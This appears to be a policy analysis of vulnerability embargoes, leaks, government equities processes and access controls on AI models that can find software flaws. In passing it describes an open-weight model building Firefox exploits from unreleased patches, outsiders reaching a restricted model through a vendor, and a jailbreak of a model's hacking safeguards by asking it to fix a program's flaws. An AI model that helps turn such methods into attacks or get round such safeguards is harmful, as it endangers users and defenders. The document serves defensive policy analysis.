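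Distillation looks less important for hacking in particular after Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot says most of the improvement remained after the security material was removed, and that material would presumably have included any exploits copied from another model. Much of the hacking skill seems to come from general coding ability. If so, blocking distillation would delay rivals only as much as it slowed their progress in coding.

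### From test scores to real targets

Equal scores may overstate how useful an open-weight model is to an attacker. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argues that such models can look strong but cope less well with unfamiliar work. GLM-5.2's longer lag on the ranges fits this view, though AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. GLM-5.3 also struggled with long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found the model completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but still behind the leading models.

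In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the same model, GLM-5.3, security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model built working attacks on six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computing. If a user loaded a malicious page, an attacker could read files on their computer and steal their saved passwords. Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview six months earlier had covered only Firefox's JavaScript engine, so in this respect the open-weight model did something harder. Open-weight models seem to have caught up in practice at turning patches into attacks, which is a narrower task than attacking a whole network.

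By 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence that criminals take time to adopt a new tool, which would give defenders a little longer than the release dates suggest. But a month is short, and attacks are hard to count when a model runs on an attacker's own machines, because its developer has no logs to check. And the PaperCut attackers were already using a cheap open-weight model in August.

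## Cases in which embargoed information leaked

A leak can end the defenders' lead in a day, whereas rival models take months to catch up. Software makers have long told selected companies about unpublished flaws under embargo, and several of those embargoes ended early.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts traffic for much of the web. In March 2014 Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, found that anyone could make a server running OpenSSL send back pieces of its memory, which might include passwords or the server's private key. The flaw, later named Heartbleed, had been in released versions for two years.

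Google had a fix by 21 March and began installing it on its own servers, but it didn't tell OpenSSL's developers until 1 April. The content-delivery company Cloudflare also knew about the flaw by around that date, and its competitor Akamai patched on 4 April. OpenSSL planned to publish on 9 April. Red Hat learned of the flaw on 6 April and offered the details to other Linux distributions that asked. Amazon, Yahoo and Cisco got no advance notice.

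The embargo on Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, ended because engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently and reported it through Finland's cybersecurity centre. When OpenSSL's developers received this second report on 7 April, they decided that others might find the flaw too and disclosed it that day. Canada's tax agency later said an intruder had used Heartbleed to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers over six hours.

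As far as anyone knows, none of the companies that had advance notice leaked the flaw to attackers, so a shorter list of recipients would not have kept it secret any longer. Which companies were safe on the first day depended on who had been told early, and that depended largely on who had contacts at Google or OpenSSL. Companies with more exposed servers than Cloudflare's had to start patching when attackers could already read about the flaw.

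### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in the way processors predict which instructions come next, and they let a program read memory it should not see. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and academic researchers found them independently. The processor makers brought in operating-system developers and the largest cloud companies, and the group agreed to publish on 9 January 2018.

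The fix for Meltdown changed the core of every affected operating system, and Linux developers make such changes in public. Late in 2017 they merged a large change unusually fast, with little explanation of why it was needed, even though it slowed computers down. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote in a public patch that AMD's processors didn't need the change, citing speculative memory access as the reason. Outsiders worked out much of the rest. The Register, a British technology site, reported a serious flaw in Intel's processors on 2 January 2018. The companies disclosed Meltdown the next day, six days before the embargo was due to end.

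Smaller cloud providers and the developers of OpenBSD, another operating system, had to start work that week. The US government's computer emergency team also learned of the flaws from the news, although Intel had told customers such as the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. Some of the first fixes made machines restart or fail to boot, and Intel told customers to stop installing one of its updates. The six lost days were probably not the main cause of these faults, because the companies had been preparing for seven months.

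This embargo held remarkably well for such a large group, lasting 216 of the planned 222 days. Solar Designer, who runs the main private mailing list for Linux flaws under that pseudonym, writes in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* (2023) that embargoes for processor flaws last from three months to more than a year. Solar Designer was glad that almost none of the flaws under these long embargoes had reached the list.

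### Microsoft's early warnings to security companies

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies technical details of flaws before patches come out, so their products can recognise attacks from the first day. It has about 100 members, who get up to five days' notice, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025).

In 2012 one member, the Chinese company Hangzhou DPtech, leaked proof-of-concept code for a Windows flaw. Microsoft expelled the company for breaking its non-disclosure agreement, Cyber Security News reports. The leak was unusually easy to recognise because attack code posted on a Chinese website days after the patch contained the same test data that the flaw's discoverer had included in the original report.

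The SharePoint attacks of 2025 are harder to interpret. In May, the Vietnamese researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, at a hacking contest. MAPP members received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The earliest notice came 14 days before the patch, so five days can't be the limit for every member. ProPublica reports that Microsoft's analysis dates the first attacks by Chinese hackers to 7 July, the same day as the last notice and one day before the patch.

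That patch only partly fixed the problem. Microsoft issued an emergency update on 20 July, amid reports that attackers had broken into government agencies, universities and energy companies, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025). The security company Eye Security counted more than 400 compromised systems.

Microsoft investigated whether a MAPP member had leaked the details. The matching dates are weak evidence of a leak, because Microsoft sends its notices shortly before a patch, so any attack that starts just before a patch also starts close to a notice. Attackers could also have learned from the contest seven weeks earlier that SharePoint had an exploitable flaw. A leak could explain the attacks on 7 July, but attackers didn't need one after 8 July, when they could study the incomplete patch.

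Microsoft limited access to the programme anyway for members in countries that require companies to report flaws to their governments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). These countries include China, where companies have 48 hours to report. The affected members now get a written description instead of working exploit code, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025).

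The restriction makes sense even if no member leaked anything, because a company can keep every promise to Microsoft and still have to tell its government. But sharing only a written description protects less than it did in 2025, because AI agents can now sometimes find a flaw from a rough hint.

### Dirty Frag

In May 2026, the fix for Dirty Frag, a Linux vulnerability, was public two days before most of the companies that needed to prepare knew about it. Dirty Frag combined two flaws in the kernel's networking code and let anyone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, reported it privately to Linux maintainers on 30 April, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag*. Nine hours later, another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, reported one of the two flaws.

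The kernel's networking developers usually fix such flaws in public without saying why the change matters. They published this fix the same way on 5 May, according to a message quoted in Schaumann (2026), *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*. Brad Spengler, a Linux security developer, then remarked publicly that the change looked like a fix for another Copy Fail. A programmer who goes by SiCk read the change, recognised the flaw and published an exploit on 7 May.

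That afternoon, Kim had told the private list of Linux distributions and asked for five days of secrecy. The embargo lasted four hours. Kim published everything the same day, saying that an unrelated third party had already released the exploit.

Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) calls this a leak by a third party, but SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, says at least one of the circulating exploits came entirely from the public fix, without contact with anyone under the embargo. The Record could not identify the third party Kim meant, so a leak of another copy remains possible. But SiCk's account is plausible because the fix had been readable for two days and Spengler had pointed it out.

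When the embargo ended, the kernel still had no fix for the second flaw. AlmaLinux and Ubuntu published patches and temporary protections by 8 May, while SUSE, Debian, Fedora and Amazon were still working on theirs. The 5 May fix had also accidentally led to another flaw, Fragnesia, which remained unfixed for about nine days. Developers wrote that fix before the embargo broke, so the early publication can't have caused the mistake.

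In open-source projects that work this way, an embargo keeps secret only the fact that a change matters. Models can now turn a public fix into an exploit within hours, so very little time may remain once anyone recognises what a change is for.

### Why linux-distros limits embargoes to 14 days

The list that Kim wrote to, linux-distros, has about 20 member organisations that build Linux distributions, including Debian, Red Hat and Amazon. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum embargo of 14 days, with fewer than seven preferred. Members may tell only those colleagues who need the information to prepare a fix, and must immediately report any leak they cause. New members need a record of releasing fixes within ten days of publication, because a slower distribution would gain little from advance notice.

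Seifried (2012), in *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format*, quotes Solar Designer's reasons for keeping embargoes short. A short embargo leaves less time for leaks, rediscovery, and a vendor mistakenly releasing its update too early. Vendors that finish first also don't have to withhold a ready update from their users while others catch up. Solar Designer added in 2023 that stored secrets make list members attractive targets. If an attacker reads a member's mail unnoticed, that is worse than publication, because only the attacker benefits.

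The limit has a drawback for complicated flaws. Johannes Segitz of SUSE, a former member, complained that people work around it by sharing the information elsewhere and telling the list once the problem is nearly solved and widely known (quoted in a later message in the same thread, *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, 2023). The rules now require a similar delay for kernel flaws, which reporters must not send to linux-distros until there is a fix. The 14 days therefore limit how long the largest group holds the secret, but a smaller group may already have held it for months.

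The limit was still 14 days in July 2026, but other projects were shortening theirs because of AI. In May the kernel developers adopted the most drastic rule, which Slashdot reported in *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, requires anyone who finds a kernel bug with AI help to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to report such a bug at about the same time, often on the same day. The person reporting the bug should still keep the code that triggers it private.

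GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, thought that rule too extreme and cut its own deadline from 90 days to 30. CPANSec, the group that handles flaws in Perl's software library, went from 28 days to 14 (*Revised disclosure delay*, 2026). Coopersmith's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) quotes a message from Jeremy Stanley, who handles security reports for the cloud software OpenStack, saying he was "sorely tempted" to give up embargoes for AI-found flaws altogether. But OpenStack was still using linux-distros in October, with embargoes of up to two weeks.

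The kernel developers' experience is mainly with flaws found by tools that many researchers have. Other people should be less likely to report flaws that only an unreleased model can find, at least until comparable models arrive. A long embargo is easier to justify for those flaws than for flaws that any subscriber to a released model could find, but a maintainer who receives a report can't easily tell which kind it describes.

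### How often embargoes fail

Heartbleed and Dirty Frag are well known partly because their embargoes failed, and few people write about an embargo that ends on the agreed day. A better estimate of the failure rate has to include the embargoes that held. Openwall publishes the dates of every report to linux-distros and its sister list for other operating systems. From January to October 2026, the lists received 139 embargoed reports, with a median embargo of 6.7 days.

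At least five of the 139 embargoes, or 3.6 per cent, ended before the planned date. One ended only a day early. Two, including Dirty Frag, ended within four hours, and both covered Linux kernel flaws. Overruns were more common: at least nine reports took more than 15 days to reach the public list, although in a few cases the details had already appeared elsewhere.

The true failure rate could be higher, because the table can't include leaks that nobody noticed. The embargoes it covers were also short, and the organisations involved shared an interest in keeping them, so the table is a poor guide to whether the same members could keep a secret for six months.

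### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

When defenders get early access to a model, information about the model can leak too. In March 2026, before Mythos had an access programme, a data leak revealed that the model existed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Competitors and attackers learned what was coming, but they didn't get the model.

In the next incident, outsiders did get to use the model. Anthropic had chosen about 50 partners for Project Glasswing, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. On the day of the announcement, a small group of non-partners got into Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. About two weeks later, Fortune (2026), citing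 Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model continuously and still had access.

The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, according to the same report. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Someone else could still have used the same route without disclosing it.

None of the 50 partners had to break a promise for this to happen, and vetting them more carefully would not have closed a route through one of Anthropic's own vendors. A developer estimating its risk therefore has to count the suppliers, contractors and staff accounts that can reach the model, as well as the organisations it selected. If each of 50 partners gives 20 employees access, a thousand people have passwords that could leak.

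### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

A simple model gives a sense of how fast the risk adds up. Suppose that n recipients share a secret, that each has the same probability p of leaking it in any month, and that the leaks are independent. The probability that the secret survives for t months is

P(secret survives) = (1 − p)^(nt)

The table assumes that p is 1 per cent a month.

| Recipients | Survives 1 month | Survives 3 months | Survives 6 months | Time until a leak is as likely as not |
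|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 89% | 70% | 48% | 5.7 months |
| 50 | 61% | 22% | 5% | 1.4 months |
| 200 | 13% | 0.2% | under 0.001% | 10 days |

The results depend heavily on the assumption that p is 1 per cent. If p is 0.1 per cent, a secret shared with 50 recipients has an 86 per cent chance of lasting three months, and one shared with 200 has a 55 per cent chance.

The cases above give some idea of which value is realistic. The 139 embargoes lasted an average of 8.6 days, or about 39 months in total. With 20 members, that is nearly 800 member-months, so five early endings amount to about 0.6 per cent per member per month. This estimate is too high if some of those five ended without a member leaking, as happened with Dirty Frag. On 9 June, 63 days after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards. One known case of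 unauthorised access among 50 partners in those two months gives a rate of about 1 per cent per partner per month, but a single case is very weak evidence.

In the formula, the risk depends on n multiplied by t, so halving the number of recipients helps as much as halving the time. A secret can also start with a few recipients and reach the rest late, which is in effect how the kernel developers and linux-distros now divide the work. If three organisations know about a flaw for two months and 20 know about it for a final week, the total is about 11 recipient-months and the chance that the secret survives is 90 per cent. If all 20 know from the start, the total is 45 and the chance falls to 64 per cent.

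Real leaks are not independent, because recipients share suppliers, software and laws. A breach at one contractor may expose the secrets of many partners at once, and China's reporting rule applied to a dozen MAPP members at the same time. If each recipient's p stays the same, this clustering makes complete secrecy more likely than the formula predicts, because the leaks are concentrated in fewer months. If all 50 recipients always leaked together, they would be no riskier than one. However, a shared contractor usually also adds a risk that p does not include.

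Differences between recipients also make matters worse. Suppose that 49 organisations each have a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a month and one careless organisation has a 45 per cent chance. The average is still about 1 per cent, but the chance of getting through the month without a leak is 52 per cent, compared with 61 per cent if all 50 organisations had a 1 per cent chance of leaking. Removing the careless organisation would raise it to 95 per cent, so finding the weakest recipient can matter far more than shortening the list.

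The monthly risk changes over time too. The group that reached Mythos Preview did so on the day of launch, when new accounts and vendor systems had had the least testing. For a flaw, the risk probably rises towards the end, as more engineers, testers and managers learn of the coming patch. Rediscovery adds a risk that doesn't depend on the number of recipients at all. If outsiders have a probability r of finding the flaw in any month, the formula becomes

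P(secret survives) = (1 − p)^(nt) × (1 − r)^t

Even a perfectly loyal group can't push the result above (1 − r)^t. Heartbleed's embargo ended through this second factor.

### Leaked flaws and leaked access

The formula treats every leak as equally final, an assumption that fits a leaked flaw better than a leaked model. An attacker who learns of an embargoed flaw can use it on many victims, but it is only one flaw, and it becomes less useful as owners install the patch. If the makers discover the leak, they can publish immediately, as Kim did, so that everyone can at least try to protect themselves.

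An intruder with access to a model can keep finding new flaws until the developer cuts off access, and still has the flaws already found after that. If an intruder finds three usable flaws a week, to take an invented figure, two weeks of access yield six, while an intruder whom the developer notices after a day probably leaves with one or none. Fast detection can therefore be worth as much as preventing some of the break-ins.

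The developer has one advantage that Microsoft lacked in the SharePoint case. The model runs on computers that the developer or its vendors control, so they may have a record of the intruder's prompts and the model's outputs. The developer could use that record to identify the flaws the intruder had found and have those fixed first. This doesn't work if someone steals the model's parameters, because the thief can then run the model elsewhere for as long as they like, without leaving the developer a record.

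The programmes of 2026 also produce many vulnerability reports that have to be kept secret. Anthropic alone has reported thousands of still unpatched flaws to open-source projects, and each report sits in at least one maintainer's inbox or private tracker. Solar Designer's warning about stored secrets applies here, since an attacker could steal some of these reports without access to the model. Shorter embargoes reduce that risk if maintainers can keep up, because fewer reports of unfixed flaws are then stored at any one time.

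## How governments and AI companies decide what to disclose and when

Some governments keep zero-days secret so their intelligence agencies can use them to break into the computers of foreign states and suspected criminals. Each flaw they keep secret also stays unpatched on the computers of people they are meant to protect. An equities process is a government procedure for deciding whether to disclose such a flaw or keep it secret ("equities" means the interests at stake). AI companies and governments now face a similar choice about entire AI models.

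### The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The White House published a charter, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, on 15 November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes it as a response to calls for openness after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked attack tools belonging to the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA spies on foreign communications and also protects the government's most sensitive networks.

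The Equities Review Board has ten members: the departments of State, Justice, Defense, the Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the CIA, the Office of Management and Budget, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and runs the secretariat. Some members look after banks, power companies or other businesses, but nobody from outside government has a seat.

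An agency that learns of a new, unpublished flaw sends it to the secretariat with a recommendation. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, which then have five business days to object. If one objects, specialists have seven more business days to reach agreement. If they can't agree, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the decision is to disclose, the software's maker should be told within seven business days where possible. When no agency objects, the maker can therefore learn of the flaw in about two and a half weeks. An objection adds at least a week, and the decision may have to wait for the board's monthly meeting.

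The charter favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. It sets out four groups of questions for the board:

- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how much harm an attack could do, and how likely others are to find the flaw.
- **Intelligence, policing and military operations:** what the flaw is worth, and whether another method would do the same job.
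- **Commerce:** how the government's relations with companies would suffer if its knowledge came out.
- **Foreign relations:** the same question about other countries.

The first group also covers patching. Board members have to consider how likely owners are to install a fix, how soon, and what share of systems would still lack it after a year. A survival curve shows these quantities, so recent scanner records could make this part of the decision much less of a guess.

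If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year until somebody discloses or fixes the flaw. But the board never reviews some flaws, because the charter exempts those covered by agreements with partners or by certain sensitive operations. A classified annex defines both categories, and the other members learn only how many flaws each agency has exempted. An older case shows how a contract can keep a flaw out of review. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of the tool and not the technical details.

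### What the disclosure figures leave out

The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. Makers had already fixed some of the rest, and the agency had kept the others secret. The percentage doesn't show how long the NSA had used a flaw before disclosing it, or whether it kept the most dangerous ones.

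The first official count, published years later, showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. Ten of them, about a quarter, had first come up for review in an earlier year, so the government had already held them for some time. The count omits how many flaws the government decided to keep, so outsiders can't calculate a disclosure rate from it.

Estimates of how many undisclosed software flaws the NSA holds are rough. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told a hacker conference in 2016 that the popular belief in a stockpile of hundreds or thousands was wrong, according to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016). He thought dozens more likely. Even a small stockpile can do a great deal of damage, as a single flaw did in 2017.

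### Britain and China

Britain's version, which the intelligence agency GCHQ published in 2018 as *The Equities Process*, also starts from a presumption of disclosure, but it gives defenders more say. The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps the public and companies protect themselves, usually supplies the chair of the board that settles contested cases, and its chief executive chairs the committee that oversees the process. At least once a year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. The process exempts flaws that an allied government has already reviewed. It also exempts flaws in software that its maker no longer supports, on the grounds that no patch would follow. Disclosure could still help owners of unsupported modems and routers, who could disconnect them if they knew about the flaws.

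Since September 2021, China's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* have required companies to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. They also bar anyone from giving unpublished details of a flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In *Sleight of Hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) trace how these reports can reach the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency.

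The state therefore usually learns of a flaw before a patch exists, and China has published no procedure for weighing defence against espionage at that point. The government also punishes companies that are slow to report. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program, to the foundation that maintains the program. The ministry then suspended its information-sharing partnership with the company for six months because Alibaba Cloud had not promptly told the government too.

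In all three systems, a government holds details of unpatched flaws. The American and British agencies found or bought most of theirs, while Chinese law requires companies to give the ministry details of flaws they want to fix. That difference matters to a developer choosing whom to admit to an access programme, as it did to Microsoft when deciding who received its early warnings.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

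EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. It let the agency take over a machine across a network without the user doing anything. *The Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, and former employees told the paper that it had produced exceptional intelligence.

The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the agency's exploit for it. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak, the WannaCry worm began using the exploit to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. It reached more than 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. On 27 June, 105 days after the patch, a more destructive worm called NotPetya used the same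 exploit.

Most of the infected computers ran a version of Windows that the March patch covered, but a 59-day delay in patching is not unusual. On Qualys' curve for 2025, between 12 and 33 per cent of vulnerable machines would still be unpatched on day 59.

Earlier disclosure would have helped mainly by giving organisations more time to patch. In an average organisation, only about 4 per cent of the machines vulnerable to Follina remained so after a year. If the NSA had told Microsoft about its flaw in 2012, perhaps a similar share of machines would still have been vulnerable when WannaCry struck. Microsoft was also still supporting Windows XP in 2012, so XP users would have received the patch routinely. By March 2017 support had ended for most of them, and Microsoft released a free XP patch to everyone only once the worm was spreading.

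Disclosing the flaw in 2012, however, would have lost the NSA five years of intelligence. Criminals could also have used the patch to write a worm, which might have done as much damage as WannaCry if they had released it two months later. The comparison depends on who gets the exploit and when, and in 2017 criminals got a finished, reliable tool that the NSA had built.

Each time an agency uses a flaw it has kept secret, it risks exposing the flaw, even without a theft. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used variants of related NSA tools starting in March 2016, more than a year before the leak, and suggested that the group had rebuilt them from traffic it captured during an NSA attack. The charter's question about whether others will *discover* a flaw covers only part of the risk that they will obtain it.

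### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Two studies published in 2017 disagree on how likely someone else is to find a given flaw independently. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, uses records of more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016. The records came from a company they call BUSBY, which develops exploits. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the flaws had since become public, and they estimate that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of a stock of zero-days within a year.

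In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris used public records of more than 4,300 serious flaws in the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL to count how often a second party reported a flaw that the developers already knew about. They estimate that between 15 and 20 per cent of such flaws are found at least twice within a year. For Android alone, the share was 20 per cent within 90 days.

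The studies looked at very different flaws. BUSBY's specialists chose flaws worth exploiting, and probably favoured ones that others would struggle to find. Bug trackers list flaws that someone has found and reported, often in products whose makers pay people to look, so flaws that are easy to find are overrepresented. The higher estimate is therefore too high for an intelligence agency's stock. Another bias lowers the figure, because nobody has a reason to report a flaw again once developers release a patch. Android's rate rose only from 20 per cent after 90 days to a little over 21 after 120, perhaps only because most of the flaws had been fixed.

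RAND's figure, by contrast, can miss rediscoveries, because Ablon and Bogart could count only those that became public. If a Russian agency found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, the records would still show the flaw as undiscovered, even though the equities process is meant to account for this kind of rediscovery.

RAND's data also support a higher annual rate than the headline 5.7 per cent. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. If the chance of exposure were the same every year, about 13 per cent would become public each year, more than twice the headline rate. This doesn't contradict the headline rate, which comes from a different calculation on the stock as a whole, but the 5.7 per cent alone makes the two studies look further apart than they are.

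A government can use these rates in a simple test. Keeping a flaw for another year makes sense only if

V > q × D

where V is the value of using the flaw, q is the chance that a rival finds or steals it that year, and D is the harm that disclosure would have prevented in that case. At a q of 6 per cent, the flaw has to be worth a seventeenth of the harm. At 20 per cent, it has to be worth a fifth. D depends on patching. Disclosure prevents little harm if the flaw is in a router that nobody updates, and a great deal if it is in a browser that updates itself.

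### Why AI search should raise the rate

Both studies predate AI models that can find flaws by themselves. More searching should mean more rediscovery. If the chance that outsiders find a flaw grows in proportion to how much they search, then

r(t) = 1 − (1 − a)^(m × t)

where a is the present yearly rate, m is the amount of search compared with the present, and t is the time in years. The table applies this to a window of 90 days.

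| Yearly rate, 2017 studies | Found within 90 days, same search | Found within 90 days, ten times the search |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.5% | 14% |
| 15% | 3.9% | 33% |
| 20% | 5.4% | 42% |

The tenfold increase in searching is hypothetical, but the table shows why the old dispute matters less than it did. Without the increase, a secret has at most about a 5 per cent chance of getting out in three months, whichever study is right, so it is fairly safe. With the increase, even RAND's rate gives a one-in-seven chance that it gets out in that time.

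The rate rises further when people search in similar ways. Human researchers specialise, and two of them may spend a year on the same browser without reading the same file. Thousands of people using the same model with similar instructions are likely to look in the same places and notice the same mistakes. Linux kernel developers have had several people report one bug on the same day, which fits this pattern, as do the duplicate findings in Anthropic's ledger. The formula understates the risk when searches are similar and overstates it for flaws that only an unreleased model can find.

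AI also reduces rediscovery in one way, because defenders use it too. If they fix a flaw within weeks, nobody has a year to find it again. But faster fixes also give an intelligence agency another reason to disclose, because a flaw that the maker will probably fix soon is worth less to keep. In the test above, AI both raises q and lowers V.

### The June 2026 export-control directive

Governments and companies face the same question about releasing a model that can find thousands of flaws as they do about disclosing a single flaw. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the company needed a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5, anywhere in the world and "until further notice", as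 quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone that night. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5. Anthropic said these were US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that the government withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

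Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm without details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company said that nobody had yet found a method that unlocked hacking abilities broadly, though it didn't claim that its safeguards were perfect. It also said that recalling a model over one narrow method would halt all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

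The government's account came mostly from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. He told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

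Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the government hasn't published its evaluation. Both could be true, since the jailbreak could have been as minor as Anthropic said while officials worried about what a better one would unlock. Anthropic's argument that other models could find the same flaws addresses the demonstration but not that worry, and a company whose main product has just gone offline has a strong incentive to describe the evidence as weak. But the government lifted the controls after 18 days without any public sign that the models had become less capable. According to DW, the conditions included a promise from Anthropic to proactively detect and address security risks, which the company said it was already doing.

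The directive's legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. For years, the department had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's powers.

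Under the equities process, ten bodies can object before the government keeps a single flaw secret. By comparison, few people had to agree to the letter that took two models away from every user. Kessler confirmed that no interagency review preceded it and said the law didn't require one. Defenders lost access along with everyone else, for two weeks at American infrastructure companies and longer for defenders abroad. Non-American maintainers, on whom much of the world's open-source software depends, were the last to get the models back.

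### Thirty days for the government

Ten days before the letter, the president signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that sets out a voluntary and more regular procedure. A developer can ask whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model", let the government use it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access, and help choose those partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting other national security officials, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

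According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Rivals keep training their models while the government has early access. If an open-weight equivalent arrives after about five months, hospitals and power companies lose a fifth of their lead to a 30-day wait, and would have lost three fifths to a 90-day one. The government can fix some of its own systems in that time, but it can also find flaws and keep them secret, and the agency that judges the models has the most use for those flaws.

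The framework that followed in August is secret, and the administration won't publish its thresholds or its list of trusted partners, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify. Keeping the thresholds secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that secrecy also leaves developers with little means of challenging a decision.

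The arrangements may not be very voluntary in practice either. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) predicted that they could come to be expected of companies. Kessler nearly confirmed this in July, saying companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's process. OpenAI had already followed it, announcing on 26 June that its next models would go first to a small group whose members it had named to the government.

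### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to publish and when. They are withholding the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They see no immediate threat to the public.

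Governments had spoken first. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies jointly announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. It also told them to find and remove several older methods, including some that websites commonly use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that British officials confirmed the next day that a new discovery existed.

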